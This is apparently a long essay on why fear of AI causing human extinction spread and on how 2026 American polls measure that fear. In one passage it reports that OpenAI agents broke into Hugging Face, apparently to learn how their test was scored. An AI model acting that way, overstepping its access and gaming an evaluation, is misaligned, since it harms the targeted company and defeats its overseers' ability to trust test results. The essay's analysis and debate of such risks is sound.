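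Hinton was a better witness than Hawking because he understood the technology and had changed his mind after seeing what it could do, while Hawking's warning relied on reasoning that was already half a century old. Hinton was also criticising the work he had spent his career on. Leaving was probably a smaller sacrifice than the headlines implied, though, because he was 75 and had other reasons to retire.

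On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement only one sentence long. It called for the world to treat reducing the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority", along with other large dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of academics and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The sentence gives no probability, date, policy or account of how extinction would happen. A researcher who put the chance at 1% could sign beside one who put it at 90%. These omissions made it easy to collect famous names, but also easy for readers to take the sentence as a forecast. In the terms of the nurse's table, the sentence is about priority, but many newspapers reported it as though it were about probability.

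Other experts objected at once. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI* quotes Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics, who thought that "there is no existential threat or any evidence for one" and that people should worry about prejudiced software already in use. A few days later, Martin Rees, who had co-founded the Cambridge centre, called AI a threat on the scale of a pandemic but did not expect it to end humanity.

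By then most readers knew enough about the feared dangers of AI for cartoonists to joke about them. In one cartoon that Nerlich describes, a man in a pub tells his friend that AI could kill humans within two years, and that on the plus side they can stop worrying about climate change.

### A blunt book and the events of 2026

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a New York Times bestseller. Unlike earlier warnings, its title leaves no room for doubt. Yudkowsky and Soares mean it almost literally, arguing that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, it will kill everyone on Earth.

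Yudkowsky and Soares add to Bostrom's argument by describing modern AI systems as grown instead of designed. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a system's behaviour looks right, but they don't choose the goals it ends up with. The two writers compare this to evolution, which favoured people who ate energy-rich food. The descendants of those people now buy artificial sweeteners, which provide almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have equally odd goals, and they think keeping people alive would do little to advance them. They also expect that humanity wouldn't survive its first serious mistake, so they want an international ban on developing superintelligence, enforced by military strikes on data centres if necessary.

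The sweetener example shows that training can produce unexpected desires, but not how far those desires will stray from what the training rewarded. People who use sweeteners also raise children and look after sick relatives, as their ancestors did, so some of the desires evolution produced still fit what it rewarded. The authors would answer that a superintelligence could pursue its unexpected desires much further than a person can. That answer depends on how powerful the system becomes, and it gives no reason to be nearly certain about what the system will want.

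In 2026 the news also covered the actions of AI systems, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves). Neither company knew about the attack at first. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how their test was being scored.

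In September the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI might wipe out humanity. His colleague Evan Hubinger echoed the warning and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade, according to *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. It proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic promised to bring in outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Within about a week, 69% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. This suggests the news reached a very wide audience, although people often claim to have followed news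 they only glanced at.

### Did the films do it?

One explanation for the spread is that films had already shown the public the danger. In the *Taipei Times* in April 2023, the historian Stephen Mihm traced the idea of a creation that turns on its maker from the golem, a clay figure in Jewish legend, through *Frankenstein* and Butler to *R.U.R.* and Hollywood. In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), an American computer that controls nuclear weapons joins with its Soviet counterpart, and the two threaten to use the weapons unless people let them rule the world. Mihm thought our ideas about AI had changed remarkably little in nearly a century.

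There is strong evidence that films shaped how people talked about AI. Musk told an American news channel in June 2014, "There have been movies about this, you know, like Terminator". That October he said that HAL, the computer in *2001*, would be "like a puppy dog" compared with what was possible, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* Some British tabloids called the Cambridge centre the centre for Terminator studies. When Boston Dynamics released a video of its robot Atlas leaping over obstacles in October 2018, people on Twitter immediately mentioned Skynet. Even Fast and Horvitz gave Skynet as an example when they defined loss of control for their study.

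Films do much less to explain when the fear spread. *2001* came out in 1968 and the first *Terminator* in 1984, decades before the public alarm. In the New York Times, the association between AI and science fiction peaked in the early 1990s, but worries about losing control of AI became more common much later. If films had been enough to spread the fear, it should have spread sooner after they came out.

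Influence also ran the other way. The mathematician I. J. Good advised Kubrick on *2001*, so people who learned about murderous computers from HAL may have been getting a dramatic version of worries Good was already writing about. Films also changed the argument. In most of them the machine wakes up and becomes hostile, whereas Hawking explained that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". A viewer who expects hatred may therefore dismiss the subject after noticing that chatbots don't hate anyone. The students of 2026 did something like this when they called the danger science fiction, so films may have produced about as much scorn as fear.

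A related explanation is ignorance. In 2024, Hilliard, who works for a company that helps others manage the risks of AI, and two co-authors argued that films, exaggerated reporting and a lack of education about AI drive the fear. They described the response to the pause letter as part of a "mass hysteria". They also cited AI experts' estimate of a 3% chance of extinction and considered it low, but with eight billion people alive, that amounts to an expected loss of 240 million lives.

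Ignorance also cannot explain why Hinton and Russell worry. Manikonda, Dudley and Kambhampati (2017) compared tweets about AI by experts and by ordinary people. Both groups were optimistic overall, but the experts were more negative. The tweets covered AI in general and not only extinction, so this is weak evidence about the fear itself, but it still counts against the idea that people worry because they know too little.

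### An old story about the end of the world

Scholars of religion have noticed that predictions about AI often resemble prophecy. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, describe how the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil borrowed the structure of their predictions from Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In those writings, believers feel out of place in a corrupt world, which will soon give way to a glorious one where they will live in purified bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil replaced sin with the failings of the brain, and resurrected bodies with uploaded minds.

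There is also some evidence of a link with religion among people who fear AI. When Musk compared developing AI to summoning a demon, he mentioned holy water. In 2010 a member of LessWrong imagined a future superintelligence that would punish everyone who had known it might exist and had not helped to create it. Other members compared this with the God they had heard about in Sunday school. In a 2016 survey of the forum, 84.2% of those who answered held no religious views, but only 29.9% came from families with none, so many had grown up around a faith they did not share. But the same is true of many other young people in Britain and America, and nobody compared the forum with a similar group that had no interest in AI.

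The main problem with Geraci and Robinson's parallel is that it fits the hopes better than the fears. In the Book of Revelation, the end of the world is part of a divine plan and the righteous are saved. In the argument that AGI is dangerous, nobody planned the disaster, nobody is saved, and engineers could prevent it by working differently. The two roughly share the belief that something terrible is coming and that people should act before it does, but so do warnings about nuclear war and climate change.

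Religion may still explain why some people find the story gripping, or why some believers talk like converts. It explains much less of the story's content, since Butler based his picture on Darwin and Wiener's first example was a checkers program.

### Do the companies gain from it?

Critics attribute the alarm of 2023 to marketing, since a company that claims its software might end humanity is also claiming that the software is extraordinarily powerful. Such claims may attract investors and lead governments to write rules that only large companies can afford to follow. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) includes the temptation to exploit economic and political turmoil among the causes of bold claims about AI.

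The executives' behaviour gives this some support. They signed a statement about extinction and kept building AI. The New Humanist describes a trend of AI leaders believing that their own superintelligence will save humanity while a rival's will destroy it. In 2016 Musk accused DeepMind of a "one mind to rule the world" philosophy, and he now considers his own company trustworthy. A leader with this view can use the danger to attract money and staff by presenting the company as the safe place to build something that others will build anyway.

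Some senior figures at AI companies dismissed the fear. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief scientist at Meta, called the doomsday talk "preposterously ridiculous", and Aidan Gomez, who ran the AI company Cohere, called it "an absurd use of our time", according to The Living Library. Both had products to promote, so if fear sold AI, they should have spread it. But they also had an interest in avoiding strict rules, so a profit motive could explain either spreading the fear or dismissing it.

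The dates also count against the idea that the worry is marketing, since Good and Yudkowsky had no AI product to sell when they developed the argument. More recently, some people have given up money. NDTV reported that Coxon left Anthropic before he owned the shares he had been promised. People can give up money for a mistaken belief, but they are unlikely to do it to advertise a former employer.

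Amodei's essay is harder to interpret. Calling for a slowdown is an odd way to sell a product, but a slowdown that everyone observed would also protect the companies already in front. Anthropic unilaterally adopted the least burdensome of his three proposals. It would give stronger evidence of sincerity if it stopped a profitable project while its competitors continued.

Commercial interest probably helps explain why executives spoke so freely and journalists gave them so much space, but it doesn't explain why many scientists outside the companies agreed. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, suggested more simply that people pass the fear on because being afraid is exciting. "Ghost stories are contagious," she said. Her explanation fits the popularity of doomsday headlines quite well, but it fits people's decisions to change careers less well.

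### Reacting to the machines

The remaining explanation, that people saw what AI could do and drew their own conclusions, accounts for little of the worry in 2014. The warnings that year were about machines that nobody had built. The recent landmarks that Hawking and his co-authors listed were self-driving cars, a computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and assistants like Siri, which probably made few people fear for humanity.

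By 2023, experts had been repeating the same argument for nine years, but public attention jumped only after people could use ChatGPT for themselves. Hinton also said that progress in the technology had changed his mind. But a chatbot that writes birthday poems doesn't by itself look like a threat to human survival, so most people probably needed both the experience of a capable machine and an expert telling them where it might lead.

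The news from Hugging Face was that agents had broken into another company to learn how a test was scored. Someone who had read Bostrom would see this as a useful means to the agents' goal, as instrumental convergence predicts, while dvd's students thought the model had only followed instructions. Both groups could agree about what the agents did and still disagree about whether it was frightening.

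Some critics think the reaction went far beyond anything the machines had done. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, collected what they considered extreme rhetoric from 2023 and early 2024. They use "technopanic" to mean an intense public, political and academic response to a new technology. *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Why We Should Pay Attention*, a preprint on the warnings from Silicon Valley, instead criticizes public debate about AI for rarely focusing on existential threats. The two works can disagree because a response is a panic only if it is out of proportion to the danger, and the size of the danger is itself disputed.

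The explanations mostly account for different parts of the worry's spread. Films gave people a picture of the danger, and the celebrities and letters of 2014 and 2015 persuaded newspapers to take it seriously. AI systems then made it seem close. Commercial interest amplified the worry from 2023, and the religious pattern may explain some of its tone.

### Where a belief comes from

None of these explanations shows that the fear is mistaken. Rejecting a belief merely because of how someone came to hold it is called the genetic fallacy. A man may think his house is on fire because he has just had a nightmare about a fire. The nightmare is a bad reason to think so, but the house may still be burning, and he has to look to find out.

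The origin of a belief can still be a good reason to hold it less firmly. Suppose a woman puts the chance that AI is seriously dangerous at 10%, and then reads a famous man's warning. If he enjoys publicity and would have given the warning whether or not the danger was real, it isn't evidence of danger, and she should stay at 10%. If he is twice as likely to give it when the danger is real, she should move to about 18%.

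Suppose that five experts warn her, that each has studied the question independently, and that each is twice as likely to warn her if the danger is real as if it is not. She should then move to about 78%. If she later learns that four of them were only repeating the first, she should go back to 18%, because she has heard only one independent warning. She has no reason to go below the 10% at which she started, since she has found no evidence against the danger.

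Something similar applies to the endorsements of 2014 and 2015. Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Musk all advised the same Cambridge centre, and they signed the 2015 letter along with its founders. Their warnings should therefore count as fewer than four separate discoveries, although they were not simply copying one another and Russell in particular could judge the matter for himself.

Learning where a belief came from matters less to people who have examined the argument for it. A student who has worked through the four steps and thinks each is probably true relies on those steps, not on Musk. If she hears that he had seen *The Terminator*, she learns nothing about whether machines would resist correction. She might reasonably ask whether the film led her to accept a weak step too readily, and recheck it.

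The same test applies to people who are not afraid. Someone who laughs at the danger because it sounds like a film is also basing their view on films. LeCun and Gomez also had commercial reasons to be calm.

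## What opinion polls show about public fear

Between mid-September and mid-October 2026, at least six national polls asked Americans about the dangers of AI. A journalist could have used them to report that 17% of the public expected AI to destroy humanity, or that 73% feared for human survival. Most of the gap comes from differences in the questions, though the pollsters also reached different people on different days.

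### Six polls in a month

The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for the news outlet Politico on 13–15 September, just after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. Seventeen percent called the risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% moderate, according to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). News reports rounded the 63% total up to two-thirds. Landymore (2026) added in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that 22% saw a very small risk or none. His headline describes the majority as terrified, but people can rate the risk as moderate without being afraid.

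CBS News and the polling company YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. Most were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share were worried that people would use the models to harm others, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Harm to people includes events far less severe than human extinction, such as an AI system wiping a hospital's records.

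Reuters and Ipsos polled 1,277 adults online over four days ending on 20 September. According to The Straits Times, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society.

Quinnipiac University also found 73% in the poll it released on 30 September, but for a different question. It asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. Thirty-eight percent were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. "Could" and "potentially" both make it easier to express concern, since people can be concerned about a possibility and still expect it not to happen.

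Quinnipiac also asked people to choose which worried them more, and 52% chose humans using AI to do harm while 33% chose autonomous AI agents. The 33% excludes people who fear autonomous agents but fear human misuse more. That probably explains why CBS found that most people worried about AI acting on its own, while Quinnipiac's figure was much lower. Both polls found more worry about misuse.

Two more polls followed in October. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that ended on 5 October, 62% of registered voters said that AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, according to Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos asked adults on 9–13 October to rate several possible consequences of AI's growth, and 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society,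 oppose more data centers* (2026). The Pulse of NH, which reprinted the article with a note on method, gives the sample as 2,545 adults and the margin of error as two points, so chance alone cannot explain the gap between the two polls.

### How 73% and 17% can both be right

Suppose a bus driver thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction. She never changes her mind, and every pollster calls her.

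| Poll | Answer | Share who gave it | Would she give it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% | Almost certainly |
| Politico | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 63% | Probably |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | 62% of voters | Yes |
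| ABC/Post/Ipsos | A high risk of human extinction | 33% | It depends on what she calls high |
| The Argument, June | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% of voters | No |
| Politico | Almost certain that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 17% | No |

Her answer to ABC is the hardest to predict. A 10% chance of rain is low, but nobody would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. She may think of either comparison, and the pollster can't tell which.

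The same reasoning works for a whole population. In a hypothetical group of a hundred people, seventeen put the chance of extinction at 95%, ten at 60%, ten at 30%, thirty-six at 10% and twenty-seven at 1%. If everybody at 10% or above is concerned, Quinnipiac would find 73% concerned. Only the first seventeen people would tell Politico that the disaster is almost certain. If "likely" means more than an even chance, 27% would call it likely, the same share Jain reported from The Argument's poll. This group could also produce the other figures in the table if some people at 30% call that a high risk, and some at 10% hesitate to call theirs moderate or to say that AI could get out of control.

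These hundred people are invented, so they show only that the results are compatible. Their estimates have a mean of 29% and a median of 10%, not far from the mean of 24% and median of 11% among the Americans AI Impacts polled.

Many poll respondents probably have no specific probability in mind, and their answers can be hard to reconcile. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 adults for Yahoo how likely various futures were. Android Central's (2025) headline was that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day, but 61% of respondents also thought it likely that AI "will never surpass human intelligence". If the headline is right, more than a tenth of the sample must have given both answers. The two answers can be consistent, since Wiener described how a fast machine could ruin people without being cleverer than they are. But few respondents probably had his argument in mind, and some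 may simply have found each statement plausible as they read it.

Offering a middle answer also makes a large difference. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys about AI in general. Pew Research Center let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did, which left only 9% more excited than concerned. ABC asked whether AI was good or bad for society, and 42% said good while 57% said bad, so people with mixed feelings seem to have picked a side. Roser still found more negative views than positive ones in every survey.

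### What has changed since 2018

Lee's survey of about 1963 asked Americans about their awe of computers but did not ask about extinction. In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults what would follow if machines could do almost all economically relevant work better than a typical person. Twelve percent expected an extremely bad result, possibly human extinction, and another 22% expected a bad result on balance. About 26% expected a good one.

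In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023, 61% of Americans said AI could threaten civilisation (Reuters, *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say*, 2023). The one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI appeared two weeks later, and the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, asked voters about it. Seventy percent agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority, according to a forum comment, *86% of voters believe AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event*. The comment also quotes a result in which 76% thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race.

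The figures of 12% in 2018, 61% in 2023 and 73% in 2026 come from three different questions, so they can't be read as a trend. The bus driver would probably not have been among Zhang and Dafoe's 12%, but she would have been in both later majorities without changing her mind.

When pollsters repeated a question about human survival, they found almost no change. In October 2026, 62% of voters told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could put humankind at risk, roughly the same share as in August 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the attack on Hugging Face and Amodei's essay all came between the two polls. These events may have changed fewer minds than the news coverage suggested. They may also have changed minds in a way this question can't detect, since a voter whose estimate of the risk rose from 10% to 40% would have said "could" both times.

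Reuters/Ipsos has also asked since March 2026 whether AI is having a positive or negative impact on society. In September, 11% called it positive and 39% called it negative, the highest negative share so far. The negative share was 36% in August. If the August sample was about the same size, the three-point difference could easily be chance, so the September high is weak evidence of a rise. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports similar figures, 35% negative and 10% positive, and adds that most Americans considered the impact mixed. Quinnipiac also found little change between March and September in the share who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which was 53% in September.

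The longest series comes from Pew, which has asked nearly every year whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, break the answers down by age. These are the percentages who were more concerned than excited:

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
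|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Concern among adults under 30 rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026. However, according to a footnote in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), the 2021 question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave recognising speech or pictures as examples, which may have sounded less threatening. A strict comparison therefore starts in December 2022, and the rise since then is slightly larger, from 29% to 55%.

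The figure for all adults has barely moved since 2023, but concern rose by 13 points among the under-30s and fell by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. McClain and Park discuss the rise but say little about the fall. Samples within one age group are smaller and less reliable than the whole survey of 3,488 people, but 12 points is a lot, and the figure for the 50-to-64 group has fallen every year since 2023.

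Most of the national rise happened between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. That period began two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT and included the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement. Pew's figures therefore can't separate the effect of using AI from the effect of hearing the warnings.

They are also weak evidence about attitudes to AGI. "Daily life" covers homework, job applications and customer service, and young people have a more immediate worry about jobs. In 2024, 61% of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over twenty years, and by 2026 this had risen to 73%. Among adults of all ages, the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose even faster, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University, 2026). Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes to AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026,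 especially among young adults, who also became more sceptical about its effect on jobs. This fits dvd's students, who expected AI to ruin them financially and dismissed the idea of a machine with aims of its own.

About 40% of the Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024 agreed with the extinction statement, compared with 70% of voters in AIPI's 2023 poll. This comparison is rough, and the true gap could be much smaller, because the students may have had more ways to avoid taking a side and a campaign group commissioned the voter poll. Still, the results do not support the idea that clever undergraduates are more frightened than the public.

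Views of AI have also worsened in Australia. In 2024, 52% of Australians told the Lowy Institute, a foreign policy research organisation, that AI's potential risks to society outweighed its potential benefits. Two years later, 64% said so, according to the institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026). However, Americans and Australians are unusually worried. When Pew surveyed people in 25 countries in 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with a median of 34% across the countries and 16% in South Korea.

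### Hackers and jobs before extinction

In ABC's poll, extinction came last among the dangers in the published results. These are the shares of Americans who saw a high risk of each:

| Possible consequence of the growth of AI | High risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| Loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
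| Human extinction | 33% |

This ranking shows how likely people think the dangers are, not how much they matter. Extinction would be so much worse than inequality that a person could reasonably worry more about it even while thinking it less likely. Still, a third of the public called extinction a high risk, about the same as the 34% who saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier.

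Job loss ranks near the top of almost every list of fears about AI. In an October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters called AI a threat to American workers, compared with 74% for foreign competition, 73% for large corporations and 60% for illegal immigration. In June, a smaller share of Americans (53%) feared that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, according to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026).

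Each year, Chapman University in California asks Americans how much they fear a long list of things. In its spring 2026 survey, fears about AI entered the top ten for the first time, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). Corrupt government officials came first, as usual, followed by another world war. AI harming the political process came third, and AI hurting the economy came seventh. These fears about AI were of institutions going wrong, which is closer to Weizenbaum's worry than to Bostrom's. People who used AI a lot were less afraid, but that could be because using it reassures them or because frightened people avoid it.

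When pollsters describe losing control of AI mildly, it worries nearly as many people as job losses do. *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (Ipsos, 2025) reports that in August 2025, 71% of Americans were concerned about AI putting too many people out of work permanently, and 67% said that AI would have unpredictable consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control. The second statement is close to step three of the argument for danger, but someone thinking of fake videos in an election could also agree with it. The gap between the two worries is large only when pollsters mention extinction or ask which issues matter most. Jain found that few of the voters who thought extinction was likely put AI among their top two issues.

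Party makes some difference, though less than on most American political issues. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), from a conservative outlet, showed that 17% on each side thought the disaster almost certain. ABC found a wider gap, with 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans seeing a high risk of extinction. In 2023 polling, Republicans had been slightly more likely than Democrats to see an eventual threat to the human race, by 78% to 75%. The questions differ, so this may not be a real reversal. But Trump has since called the warnings a hoax, and some of his supporters may have taken their view from him.

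### Who wants to slow down?

Many more people want to slow or stop AI development than see a high risk that AI will cause human extinction. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American companies should do, 47% of respondents wanted them to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated. The combined 77% is more than twice the share who told ABC that the risk of extinction was high, so that group would make up less than half of the support even if all of them favoured slowing or stopping.

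People have many reasons besides fear of superintelligence to want AI to slow down. The Pulse of NH reports that 66% of Americans opposed building new data centres in the country and 72% opposed one in their own community. Someone worried about noise and electricity bills may want AI to slow down without having any opinion about superintelligence. Others may distrust the people in charge, since 74% told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

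Support again depends on the alternatives:

- Politico offered a choice between pausing, because AI is already "good enough" and a pause would reduce the risks, and continuing, because more advanced AI could bring large benefits. A pause won by 48% to 31%.
- Reuters/Ipsos asked in September whether slowing down would be good or bad. Fifty-five percent said good and 13% said bad, which left about a third who were unsure or didn't answer.
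- CBS found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely.

Differences in wording could explain why the CBS result seems to clash with the 30% in Quinnipiac's poll who wanted to stop. Someone could reject stopping "completely" but choose a temporary halt "until their safety can be evaluated."

Safety rules attract even more support. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans said companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. The question included a possible drawback, but many people already want development to slow. Including a drawback they disliked would test their support better.

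Most people in the CBS poll thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, although they also wanted development to slow down. When Reuters/Ipsos asked people to choose in September, 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% thought it more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Neither pollster asked about a case where the United States slows down and China doesn't. The cadets at West Point raised this difficulty with Chalmers.

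The public was also less cynical about the warnings than dvd's students. About half of respondents in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction are sincere, and 26% considered the warnings marketing. People who think these leaders are sincere may still not trust them with AI.

### The public and the researchers

AI researchers have answered similar questions, and the wording affects their answers too. AI Impacts ran its largest survey of them in 2023, inviting people who had published at leading AI conferences. About 15% replied, or 2,778 people. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

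Another randomly chosen group of researchers estimated the chance that the same disaster would happen because people could not control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, higher than the first group's median for the disaster happening through AI in any way. If the two groups held similar views, these estimates are inconsistent, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. Mentioning a particular route to disaster probably made it easier to imagine. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance.

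The survey produced an even larger discrepancy about dates. Researchers as a group gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave the same chance that machines would be able to take over every occupation by 2116. An occupation is largely a set of tasks, so the two dates should not be 69 years apart. AI specialists evidently don't have a settled forecast that a careful pollster could simply record.

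Critics have raised other objections to these surveys besides inconsistent answers. Dietterich complained that merely asking the question promotes the idea of an existential threat. A researcher who has never considered extinction will usually write down a number when asked for one, and 5% may look like a polite way of saying "very unlikely". In the experiments that compared answer formats, people gave far lower estimates when they could answer in odds.

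Only 15% of the people invited answered, so if half of those who answered gave a figure of 5% or more, they were only about 7.5% of everyone invited. Nobody knows what the others would have said. Researchers who find the subject silly may have ignored the invitation, but so may worried ones who were busy, so counting everyone who didn't reply as calm would be just as arbitrary.

Still, the critics have not shown that researchers think the risk is negligible, since anyone who considered the question absurd could have written zero. About two-thirds of the researchers thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, though many of them still saw a serious chance of disaster.

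Researchers and the public appear to differ only modestly on the risk of extinction. The researchers' median was 5%, compared with 11% among AI Impacts' American participants, and a change of wording alone raised the researchers' figure to 10%. They differ far more about AI in ordinary life. In 2024 Pew asked roughly 1,000 American AI experts the same question about concern and excitement that it asks the public. Fifteen percent of the experts were more concerned than excited, compared with 51% of the public, and 47% were more excited than concerned, compared with 11% of the public. Sixty-four percent of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 39% of the experts. The experts know more about the technology, but they also earn their living from it and are less likely than bus drivers, for example, to imagine it taking their jobs.
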